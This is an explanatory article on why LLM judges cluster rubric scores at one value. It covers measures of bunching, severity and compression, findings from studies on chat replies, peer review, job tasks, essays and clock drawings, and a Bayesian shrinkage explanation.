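# Score bunching in LLM judges: why rubric scores cluster at one value, and what model size and strict prompts change

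## What is score bunching, and how is it measured?

Score bunching occurs when a language model grades a set of outputs on a numerical scale and gives a large share of them the same score, such as 8 out of 10, even though the outputs differ in quality.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. An LLM judge is an LLM used to grade outputs written by models or people. Developers use LLM judges mainly because expert human grading is slow and expensive. The judge's prompt usually contains a rubric, which sets out the criteria and describes what each score means. The description of a score is called its anchor.

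An LLM judge can grade each output on its own, which is called pointwise scoring, or pick the better of two outputs, which is called pairwise comparison. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade mathematical work, associates pairwise comparison with collecting preferences and pointwise scoring with tasks that need absolute judgements, such as rubric grading and feedback to students. Bunching mostly affects pointwise scoring, because a judge that has to pick a winner can't easily give both outputs the same score.

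### Easton's voting agent

In *Why your LLM gives everything an 8/10*, Colin Easton describes a small and unusually clear case of score bunching. He built an agent to vote on posts in The Colony, a social network whose members are all AI agents. An older agent upvoted more than 80% of posts, so an upvote meant little more than "not spam", and he wanted the new agent to be more selective. For each post, a Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion parameters returned a whole number from 1 to 10 and a short reason. Ordinary code then upvoted posts that scored 9 or more, downvoted those that scored 3 or less, and cast no vote on the rest.

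The rubric had an anchor for every score. These are the ones around the upvote line:

| Score | Anchor in the first version |
| --- | --- |
| 9 | "Original technical work with a reproducible artifact (code, schema, benchmark, dataset, working demo)"; the minimum for an upvote |
| 8 | An original insight of some substance, tied to "a concrete handle" such as a name, a number, a file or a link |
| 7 | Useful, but derived from other people's work: a good summary, say, or a decent question |

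The first live run covered 22 posts, all of which Easton describes as substantive. Seventeen of them got an 8. None got a 9, so the agent upvoted nothing. The run log also shows four downvotes, which means that four posts scored 3 or lower and the remaining post scored between 4 and 7. The judge therefore did use the bottom of the scale. The bunching was among the higher scores, where Easton had expected a mix of 6s, 7s, 8s and 9s. The judge gave different reasons for the same score: one 8 cited a schema draft, and another cited an anti-pattern that cut across software layers.

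Easton draws three general claims from this:

- Bunching is structural. It comes from the way developers train these models, and the quality of a particular model has little to do with it.
- A bigger model doesn't move it. The reasons get sharper and the scores stay put.
- Telling the judge to "be strict" doesn't move it either.

Developers begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They train it further on requests and suitable replies to produce an instruction-tuned model, which does what a user asks. They usually then add preference training, in which people compare responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response people would prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to Easton, RLHF rewards helpful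 reviewing over harsh reviewing, so a competent post gets a competent-looking score.

The case is too small to test these hypotheses. It has 22 posts, one rubric and one person's judgment of what the posts deserved. Easton tried a second, smaller model and saw the same cluster, but he gives no figures for a strict prompt (an instruction to grade harshly that leaves the criteria unchanged). He also ran no base model, so he could not separate the effect of preference training from the effect of a loose anchor at 8. He reports fixing the problem by rewriting the rubric, without any retraining, which counts slightly against the idea that preference training keeps the scores clustered.

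### Location, spread and order

"Everything gets an 8" runs together several properties of a set of scores. A made-up example pulls them apart. People have scored ten outputs, and three judges score the same ten, listed here from the worst output to the best:

| Grader | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Modal share | Tied pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 7.5 | 1.50 | 20% | 4 of 45 |
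| Judge A | 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7.9 | 0.54 | 70% | 22 of 45 |
| Judge B | 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 5.9 | 0.54 | 70% | 22 of 45 |
| Judge C | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.5 | 1.50 | 20% | 4 of 45 |

Location is where the scores lie on the scale. A judge is severe if it scores lower than the human reference and lenient if it scores higher. Spread is how much the scores vary. The standard deviation measures this as their typical distance from their mean. A judge shows compression if its scores vary less than the reference scores for the same outputs. Order is whether better outputs get higher scores, and a judge that separates better outputs from worse ones has good discrimination.

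Judge A is roughly what Easton saw, a bit lenient and badly bunched. Judge B is Judge A with two points taken off every score. B is harsh on average, 1.6 points below the humans, and still gives seven of the ten outputs the same score. Judge C is even harsher but has no bunching. An analyst can easily correct C's harshness by using a calibration set (outputs that also have human scores) to estimate the two missing points, then adding them back. Adding a constant or stretching the scale can't separate the seven outputs that A scored 8, because equal scores stay equal.

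*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives an example close to Judge C. A worker with paralegal experience rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale on which 7 means acceptable. A judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker, but the worker would accept three of them and the judge none. The paper also reports an audit of 33 judge configurations against real workers' ratings of AI responses to job tasks. Two of the judges ordered pairs of responses almost equally well (0.595 and 0.596, where 0.5 is chance), but their average scores were 4.4 points apart.

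### The measures, and what each one leaves out

Here is how the three judges come out on the measures that studies of LLM judges commonly report, or on simple versions of them:

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference from humans | +0.4 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Slope on human scores | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
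| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| AUROC (human score of 8 or more = good) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Within one point of the human score | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Modal share, the fraction of outputs that receive the judge's most frequent score, is the most direct measure of bunching. In Easton's run it was 17 of 22, or 77%. It ignores how the remaining scores are spread, and it depends on how fine the scale is. A judge that gives 84s, 85s and 86s in equal numbers has a modal share of only 33% but still separates the outputs very little. Counting the different scores a judge uses is no better, because a score given once counts as much as one given thousands of times. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model grading from 0 to 100 that gave one of just four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) 70.2% of the time. The paper instead uses an effective number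 of levels, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of outputs at each score. For Judge A that is 1 / (0.2² + 0.7² + 0.1²), or about 1.9 levels, compared with 5.6 for the human scores.

The tie rate is the share of pairs of outputs with equal scores. Some outputs are equally good, so a judge's tie rate should be compared with the tie rate of reference scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score several responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The judge tied 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, compared with only 16.1% for the reference scores.

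For compression, the usual number is the judge's standard deviation divided by the humans', with values under 1 meaning that the judge's scores vary less. The ratio has nothing to do with order, so random scores can do well on it. It can also miss bunching completely. Suppose a fourth judge gives 6 to the five worst outputs and 9 to the five best. Its standard deviation is exactly 1.5, the ratio is a perfect 1.00, and 20 of the 45 pairs are tied. Even mild compression can matter when scores pile up near a cut-off: in the audit by Lyu and Thompson, GPT-OSS-120B had a ratio of 0.83 and an average only 0.12 points above the workers', but it rated 78.4% of responses acceptable where the workers accepted 61.1%. (A related ratio in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) runs the other way, with values *above* 1 marking a judge less sensitive to quality differences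 than people are.)

The slope of a straight line fitted to judge scores against human scores is the rise in the judge's score for each extra human point. For Judge A, it is 0.29. The slope equals the Pearson correlation times the ratio of the judge's standard deviation to the human one, here 0.80 × 0.36, so a low slope may come from a narrow spread of judge scores, poor ordering, or both.

Apparent compression may also come from errors in the human scores. If a rater is too generous to an essay, it can land among the "best", and a judge that doesn't make the same error will score it lower. Likewise, an essay scored too harshly can land among the "worst", and the judge will score it higher. This is regression to the mean, and it can make a judge look compressed even if it isn't. Sunkavalli (2026) encountered the problem in *LLM Judges as Raters*, using 977 Brazilian practice essays scored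 out of 1,000. Twelve judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth, which looks like severe compression. Sunkavalli then took four sets of English essays with two independent human raters each, sorted the essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other's. Compression held up on two sets, was absent on a third and reversed on the fourth. Slopes against a single noisy human score therefore probably exaggerate compression, by an amount that is hard to guess in advance.

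Rank correlation measures only how closely two sets of scores agree in order. Spearman's correlates the ranks of the scores, and Kendall's compares the number of pairs in the same order with the number in the opposite order. Subtracting two points from every score a judge gives changes neither, so A and B get the same figure. Pearson's correlation also ignores a constant shift. The twelve judges on the Brazilian essays all had Pearson correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

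A respectable correlation can also hide many ties. Judge A's correlation is 0.78, but it ordered only 22 of the 41 pairs in which the humans had a preference. Lyu and Thompson give 1 for a correct order, 0 for a reversed one and ½ for a tie, and also report coverage (the share of such pairs that the judge orders at all). Judge A scores 0.77 with coverage of 54%. Their most extreme case was Llama-3.3-70B, which gave nearly constant scores. It was right on 63.1% of the pairs it ordered, but it ordered only 5.1% of them. With half credit for ties it scored 0.507, about the same as random guessing. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, use a simpler method, counting ties first as wrong and then as right. For Judge A this gives 54% and 100%, a gap due entirely to ties.

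Correlations can also be misleading when they pool outputs from different tasks. In Landesberg's data, the correlation was 0.47 over all responses but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The judge and the reference largely agreed on which prompts drew good or bad answers, which doesn't help when choosing among four answers to one prompt. Picking the answer the judge scored highest captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have achieved.

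AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies where outputs fall into two groups, such as correct and incorrect. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines it, for models' confidence scores, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with half credit for ties. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. If outputs that people scored 8 or more count as good, the example has 25 pairs of one good and one bad output. Judge A orders 13 of them correctly and ties 12, so its AUROC is (13 + 6) / 25 = 0.76. Judge B's is the same. Raising every score equally leaves AUROC unchanged, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats as a limitation and *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) treats as an advantage when comparing judges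 that score at different levels. Both are right, because the level matters when scores are checked against a pass mark but not when they are only used to rank outputs.

Agreement rates can be misleading when scores bunch. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists percentage agreement among the standard checks of a judge against people, along with Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) and Spearman's correlation. Researchers often loosen agreement to "within one point", which can reward bunching. Judge A is within one point on eight of ten outputs, while Judge C, which puts the outputs in exactly the right order, is within one point on none. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found something similar with clock drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment, scored from 0 to 5. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings,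 about the same as a vision model trained for the task (91%). But it gave a 5 to only 22% of the drawings that deserved one, and it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0.

Some researchers fit a statistical model that estimates several of these properties together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, on ratings of hateful comments. For each step up the response scale it sets

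log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the rater picks response k, θ belongs to the comment (how hateful it is), δ to the survey question, α to the rater (severity) and τₖ to the step from one response to the next. If the scale works, the τs rise from step to step. For a question about violence they came out in no sensible order, although the LLM raters agreed with one another well (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). So raters can agree closely while the categories they are using don't work as a scale. *Skewed Score*, a framework on the website of Britain's AI Security Institute, takes a similar route with regression models that separate the grader's influence on a score from that of the graded item.

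### When a cluster is an error

These numbers can show that a cluster is a mistake only if the outputs differ. Ten copies of one essay should all get the same score. Easton calls the posts in his sample real and well written, and the anchor for 8 required original insight with a name, a number, a file or a link. Most of the 17 posts quite possibly met that standard. If so, the judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric was too coarse to pick out the best posts, which needs a different fix from a judging error. Nobody scored the posts independently, so the run can't show whether most of them met the standard.

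Better-designed studies first establish that the items being scored differ in quality. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 clock drawings at each human score (all 97 available at score 0), so a narrow band of judge scores couldn't simply reflect a narrow range of drawings. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) has judges score answers to science and mathematics questions with known solutions. When quality is more subjective, the reference score is itself someone's opinion. Lyu and Thompson had only one worker's rating for each response, and they acknowledge that their data can't show whether the worker or the judge is wrong when the two disagree.

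## How common is bunching, and is the favoured score always generous?

Researchers have found score bunching in most of the settings where they have looked for it. The favoured score is often generous, as in Easton's run, but on some tasks judges' scores cluster well below those of human raters, and on others judges score higher than humans at the low end of the scale and lower at the high end. Few studies report the modal share, so most of the evidence comes from ties, standard deviations and counts of the scores used.

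*The Format is the Filter* reports one of the larger counts, in which three judges scored 15,406 replies from UltraFeedback, a public collection of chat prompts with several model replies to each. On a 0–100 scale, the effective number of levels was only 7 to 12. That is two or three times the number on a 1–5 scale, although the 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many available scores. With yes-or-no verdicts, two or more replies tied for the top score in 77–78% of prompts. The scoring format affected the results far more than the choice of judge model did.

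### Chat replies and research papers

Girrbach and colleagues tested twelve judges, three of them trained specially for judging, on pairs of replies that the judges should be able to tell apart. They drew 5,000 prompts from a training collection that gives each prompt a preferred reply and a rejected one. The judges scored each reply on its own, on both a 1–5 and a 1–10 scale. Each judge scored each reply ten times, with some randomness in its output.

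Preferred replies nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10. Rejected replies scored only slightly lower, and two of the larger judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave them average scores between 7 and 8.

To see how often this produced ties, Girrbach and colleagues compared the scores with GPT-4's preferences, counting ties first as wrong (strict agreement) and then as right (lenient agreement). Lenient minus strict is therefore the share of tied pairs, and whatever lenient agreement leaves over is the share in which the rejected reply came out ahead. Here are three of the twelve judges:

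| Judge | Scale | Strict | Lenient | Tied | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 92.6% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 88.3% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–5 | 29.4% | 91.6% | 62.2% | 8.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–10 | 42.7% | 82.4% | 39.7% | 17.6% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 85.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 68.1% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

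Across all twelve judges, ties made up 42.5% to 69.0% of pairs on the five-point scale and 22.9% to 47.7% on the ten-point scale. The finer scale broke many ties, but for InternLM2.5 it did so about as well as chance, adding 17.4 percentage points of correctly ordered pairs and 17.8 points of reversed ones. Llama 70B did better, with 11.1 points more correct pairs and 4.3 more reversed.

The ties are good evidence of weak discrimination. Whether the scores were *too* generous is harder to say, because nobody gave these replies human scores. A rejected reply is only the one that GPT-4 liked less, and it may still be good. The anchor for 7 on the ten-point scale describes a strong reply that follows the instruction thoroughly and has minor issues of depth, precision or nuance, which probably fits a lot of what current models write. People rate chat replies above the midpoint too. In two other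 collections that Girrbach and colleagues used, the human averages were 3.49 and 3.81 out of 5, but with standard deviations of 1.41 and 1.10, so people who were fairly generous on average still spread their scores widely. (There is also an oddity in the ten-point prompt. As printed in the paper's appendix, it asks for a whole number from 1 to 5 and then gives a rubric that runs to 10. The judges evidently followed the rubric, if the slip was in the prompt they saw at all.)

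*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five LLM judges with human experts on 302 model-written answers about Arabic culture. Every judge except GPT-5.4 was more lenient than the experts. The rubric consisted mostly of faults to look for, so a judge that overlooked a fault gave too high a score even if it was not reluctant to criticise. Grok 4.3, one of the lenient judges, averaged only about 2 percentage points above the experts but typically missed their score by 13 points, because it scored some answers far too high and others far too low.

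Judges are also lenient about research papers, although the human reviewers in this comparison were unusually tough. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compares model-written reviews with human ones for papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The human scores averaged 4.3, with a standard deviation of 1.9. GPT-5's averaged 6.8, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and a Llama and a Qwen model both averaged 7.9, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.7. The Llama and Qwen scores come closest to what Easton saw, since a long run of 8s with a few exceptions would give similar figures. They are also of little use to an editor, because they hardly separated accepted papers from rejected ones. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones, and GPT-5 scored them 0.87 points higher.

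Two other studies of peer review also found that AI reviewers scored papers higher than people did. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), five AI reviewers with an ordinary reviewing prompt read 120 ICLR papers, and their averages were 0.42 to 2.93 points above the human average. The most lenient, a Gemini 3.5 model, averaged 7.7 where people averaged 4.8, yet its scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the human ones, so a very lenient reviewer's scores can still give some information about which papers are better. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports averages of 7.3 for GPT, 6.1 for Claude and 4.3 for people, and a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores. On 8,015 papers, human scores also predicted acceptance better than AI scores did (an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.71), although that comparison favours people because their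 reviews helped to decide which papers were accepted.

### Job tasks: one constant 8 and several harsh judges

Generous scoring is the minority pattern in the audit by Lyu and Thompson. The workers in their data had experience in the occupations the tasks came from, and they rated how a manager would view each AI response. On the scale they used, 1 means starting again from scratch, 7 means minimally sufficient without edits, 8 means average quality and 9 means superior quality. The workers' average was 6.97 across the 4,501 ratings used for testing.

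Of the 33 judge configurations, 29 averaged below the workers, and the median configuration was 1.18 points below. That count makes severity look better established than it is, because more than half of the configurations are versions of a single small Qwen model with different prompts or training. A fairer sample is the six off-the-shelf models that scored responses one at a time:

| Judge | Average compared with workers | Responses rated acceptable (7 or more) |
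| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −1.09 | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.41 | about 44% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −2.50 | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Workers | 0 | 61.1% |

Llama-3.3-70B, the judge that could order only about one in twenty of the pairs that workers told apart, gave almost every response an 8. Its average was less than a point too high, though, because the workers were fairly generous themselves.

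The harsh judges bunched as well, though much less. Haiku, GPT-5.4-mini and Opus typically ordered about two-thirds of the pairs where the workers had a preference and tied the rest. Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini also scored the full collection of 45,796 responses, and each gave a 9 to fewer than one response in 2,000, so their top score was in practice 8.

Lyu and Thompson also tested two versions of Qwen further trained on tens of thousands of the workers' ratings. When scoring responses one at a time, both versions overshot the workers by about 1.2 points, clustered their scores at 8 and 9, and ordered only about half of the pairs. Lyu and Thompson don't identify the cause, but the result shows that a model can go from scoring harshly to clustering at generous scores after training on human ratings, even when those ratings average only about 7.

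Random errors by individual workers can't explain the harshness, since they would cancel out over thousands of ratings. A shared tendency among workers to rate too leniently could explain some of it. For instance, workers may check facts less carefully than a model does, though the data can't confirm or rule this out.

The Llama result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that some models simply bunch and others don't. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, Llama 70B had the highest strict agreement of all twelve judges on both scales. But on job tasks, with a different rubric and a prompt asking it to answer a 35-question survey as if it were the worker, it could barely tell responses apart.

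### Student essays

Essay grading gives the clearest evidence of severity. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses, meaning they were fixed before any data was collected, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Twelve judges from four providers scored 2,377 essays (977 Brazilian and 1,400 in English) three times each.

The Brazilian rubric awards up to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five skills, for a maximum of 1,000. Eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than the human reference. The exception was again Llama-3.3-70B, which averaged 30 points above it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, averaging 189 points below. The 219-point gap between these two is about 44 points per skill, more than a full step of the rubric, even though all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores. The human scores came from websites where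 students submit practice essays, and little is known about the graders. If the graders were too generous, fewer judges would count as harsh, but the gap between the judges would stay the same.

The English essays have a better reference, because two trained raters scored each one. All eleven remaining judges (a provider had withdrawn access to the twelfth) averaged below the human raters on all four sets of essays. The shortfall was between 1% and 42% of the score range, while the two human raters differed from each other by at most 1%.

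Severity also changed with the rubric, so a judge's severity on one rubric is a poor guide to its severity on another. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to harsh (a Kendall correlation of 0.89), but a rewording in English changed the order much more (0.56). Asking for a single overall score on the Brazilian essays, instead of five separate scores, made some judges harsher by up to 0.79 of a human standard deviation and others more lenient by up to 0.41.

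Compression is less consistent than severity. It held up in Sunkavalli's check against a second human rater on only two of the four English sets. On those two, all eleven judges scored essays further below the human score as the essays got better. The first rater's scores showed the opposite trend in the same comparison, so rater error probably doesn't explain the result there. The pattern reversed on one set, which consisted of long narratives.

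*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five openly available models on nearly 40,000 English essays from three collections, with two prompts. All 30 combinations of model, collection and prompt averaged below the human scores, by 0.05 to 1.57 points on five- or six-point scales. The models were harsh mainly on language. On one collection, with a prompt that only named the traits, Llama 3.1 70B scored content 0.18 points above the human raters, organisation 0.24 below and language 0.50 below. On English learners' essays, it scored cohesion 0.12 points below the human raters, but grammar and conventions such as spelling and punctuation were each more than a point below.

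The same model's scores varied less than the human scores on all ten of the traits and overall ratings tested. The standard deviation for content was 0.70 for the model and 0.99 for humans, and for grammar it was 0.54 and 0.69. Some of this difference may be rating error, which widens the spread of human scores. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also finds compression on the English learners' essays, and there the judges disagreed with human raters much more than human raters disagreed with each other. One judge was within one level of the human score on 64.3% of ratings, while two human raters were within one level of each other on 98.2%. When a judge is both severe and compressed, its scores start low and rise too slowly as essays improve, so the best essays lose the most.

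Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters make allowances for a writer's age and first language. Their prompts didn't give the models this information, so the models may have scored learners against the standard of a fluent adult. This explanation fits the harsh grammar scores and mild content scores, but the researchers didn't test it by adding the missing information.

### Scores pulled in from both ends

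A judge can also be too generous to poor work and too harsh on good work, so that its average looks about right. Zhang and colleagues found this with their clock drawings, on a scale where 0 means not recognisable as a clock and 5 means accurate. GPT-5 raised most of the 0s to a 1 and gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings that deserved a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more extreme, giving a 5 to only 3 of those 100. GPT-5 made the same kinds of error on a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

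Some of this is unavoidable, because any error on a drawing that deserves a 0 must be upwards and any error on one that deserves a 5 must be downwards. A vision model trained on the task faces the same limits, but it erred towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5's scores also rose more slowly with the human scores, but the difference in slope was 0.049, with a 95% interval that nearly reached zero (0.002 to 0.096). GPT-5 therefore seems to compress the scale modestly more than these limits require.

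Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as reluctance to give extreme scores. They point out that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, so it could clearly use the top score. But it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5, which suggests that it could barely tell the two groups apart. A judge with no reluctance could produce those numbers if it couldn't see the difference, or if the human raters had drawn the line between 4 and 5 inconsistently.

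They also tried two changes to the prompt. One added 30 example drawings, five for each score, in case GPT-5 lacked a visual reference for the scores. The other removed the medical language, in case words such as "neuropsychology" had made the model cautious.

| Prompt | Average error (points) | Correct on drawings scored 0 | Correct on drawings scored 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
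| Rubric and 30 examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Medical language removed | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples more than doubled the number of correct 5s, so much of the error on the best drawings arose because the written rubric didn't show where a 4 ends and a 5 begins. The examples helped much less with the worst drawings. GPT-5 still overrated about six in ten of these, which come from the patients a screening test most needs to catch. Removing the medical language made the scoring worse, which is evidence against the idea that this language had caused the model's caution.

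An average near the middle can also come from two separate clusters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps. It gave each of the 15 answers used to compare graders either 3.5 or 7.5. Its average over a larger set of 150 gradings was 5.03, though it scored almost no answers near 5. Haiku was in effect marking pass or fail. Its written reasons were coherent legal analysis, much as Easton's judge gave sensible and varied reasons for its 8s.

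### Which tasks go with which pattern?

In these studies, judges' scores clustered at generous values for chat replies and research papers, were harsh for student essays and most responses to job tasks, and were squeezed toward the middle for clock drawings. A preference for text written by models can't be the main explanation for this pattern, because researchers submitted the papers that judges overrated, and models wrote the job-task responses that most judges marked down. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) does offer some evidence of such a preference. In it, one LLM rated feedback to students, scoring teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did and an LLM's feedback higher.

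The human reference probably matters more, because people's standards vary widely between settings. ICLR reviewers average between 4 and 5 out of 10, while the workers averaged almost 7 out of 9. A judge that gave everything a 6 would look lenient beside the reviewers and harsh beside the workers. Differences in human standards can't explain all of the results, though. Opus averaged about 3.7 out of 9 on job tasks, which is low by most standards, and the six models in that table disagreed by up to four points about the same responses.

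Telling whether a judge is harsh or lenient therefore requires human scores on the same task, and a few may be enough. Kucia and colleagues worked out how many essays this took. For the English learners' essays, five were usually enough. Small average errors took many more essays to detect, in one case 1,460 for a difference of about a twentieth of a point.

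## Why do outputs of different quality earn the same score?

Some bunching would happen with any rater, human or model. The rubric's description of a score can be so broad that it fits every competent output. A rater who sees outputs one at a time has nothing to compare them with. A rater who is unsure of an output's quality does best to guess near the average. All three causes can operate at once, and it is often impossible to tell them apart from the scores alone.

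### Broad anchors

A judge can read a rubric correctly and still give most outputs the same score, as Easton's anchors show. A mildly interesting insight with one link met the anchor for 8, and so did an excellent one, which couldn't reach 9 without a reproducible artifact.

If broad anchors cause bunching, human scores should bunch too, and sometimes they do. HelpSteer2 is a public collection of chat replies that people scored from 1 to 5 on several attributes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a rule that ignored the replies and always gave each attribute's most common score matched 60.0% of the human scores on a sample of 90 replies. The three LLM judges in the main test matched between 39.2% and 54.6%. The rule had an advantage because it took the most common scores from the same 90 replies. The result also doesn't show whether the human scores bunched because the anchors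 were too broad or because the replies were alike.

Rewriting the anchors can help tell these possibilities apart, since outputs that differ in quality should get different scores under finer anchors. Easton's success with a new rubric suggests that overly broad anchors were at least part of the problem in his run.

### Scoring without a comparison

Girrbach and colleagues attribute the high, similar scores in their data to judging each reply without comparing it to others, because most replies look strong on their own. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) gives the same explanation, but its example of a score that judges favour is 1, so the lack of comparison doesn't necessarily lead to high scores. Neither paper tests the explanation directly.

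GPT-5 could often pick the better of two replies even when it had given them the same score. Landesberg had it judge 7,000 pairs of replies, first by scoring each reply alone and then by comparing the two directly. When GPT-5 scored each reply alone from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it saw both replies, it declared a tie on only 3.9%, although the prompt allowed ties. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores tied but one reply had a higher reference score. When GPT-5 compared the replies in these pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94.1% for pairs whose reference scores were far apart.

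Sums of money make a cleaner test, because the true differences are known exactly. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted curves in which the rating grows with the amount raised to a power ρ. If ρ is 1, a £10 win rates ten times as high as a £1 win, and if ρ is close to 0, the two rate about the same. GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated the amounts under three conditions:

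| How the model rated the amounts | ρ | Rating of £10 relative to £1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each alone, in a separate prompt | 0.16–0.20 | 1.4–1.6 times |
| One at a time, with its earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 2.2–3.6 times |
| All together in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 | 7.4–9.5 times |

A model can tell £10 from £1, so poor perception can't explain the flat ratings in the first row. People's feelings about money level off too, but much less sharply (a standard estimate of ρ from people's choices is about 0.88). A base model also gave very flat ratings to amounts shown alone, with ρ at about 0.07, so preference training probably isn't necessary for the effect. This experiment doesn't show whether ratings of essays or code follow the same pattern.

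The outputs may also be close in quality. In Landesberg's data, differences between replies to the same prompt accounted for only 19% of the variance in reference scores, and differences between prompts accounted for the rest. The replies were similar partly by design, since three of the four in the main comparison came from one Llama model and the fourth from a larger Llama. But far fewer of these replies tied on the reference scores than on GPT-5's scores, so similarity can explain only part of the bunching.

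### Why an uncertain rater guesses near the average

Suppose the true quality q of the outputs follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The judge can't observe q, only an impression x, which is q plus random noise with mean zero and standard deviation t. When x is well above m, usually the output is better than average and the noise has also raised x, so the best estimate of q lies between m and x.

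Bayes' rule gives the exact point. Given the impression x, the probability of each possible quality q is proportional to

exp(−(q − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(x − q)² / 2t²)

The first factor is largest for qualities near the average, and the second for qualities near the impression. Their product peaks where (q − m)/s² = (x − q)/t², and solving for q gives

best guess = m + k(x − m), where k = s² / (s² + t²)

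With no noise, k is 1 and the best guess is x. As noise increases, k falls toward 0 and the best guess for every output moves toward m. The impressions have variance s² + t², which equals s²/k, so the standard deviation of the best guesses is k × s/√k, or s√k. Whenever there is noise, the guesses therefore vary less than true quality does, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

Take m = 8, s = 0.8 and t = 1.2 on a ten-point scale. Then k is about 0.31, and the standard deviation falls from 0.8 to 0.44. After rounding to whole numbers, about 47% of the true qualities are 8s, but about 74% of the best guesses are. High scores nearly disappear. About 3% of outputs deserve a 10, but an output would have to make an impression of 12.9 to get one, which happens less than once in 2,000 outputs. Here is how the share of 8s changes with the noise:

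| Noise (t) | k | Standard deviation of best guesses | Share scored 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 47% |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 62% |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 74% |
| 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 95% |

Better perception alone can't flatten the score distribution. Even a judge with perfect perception gives 47% of outputs an 8, because 47% deserve one.

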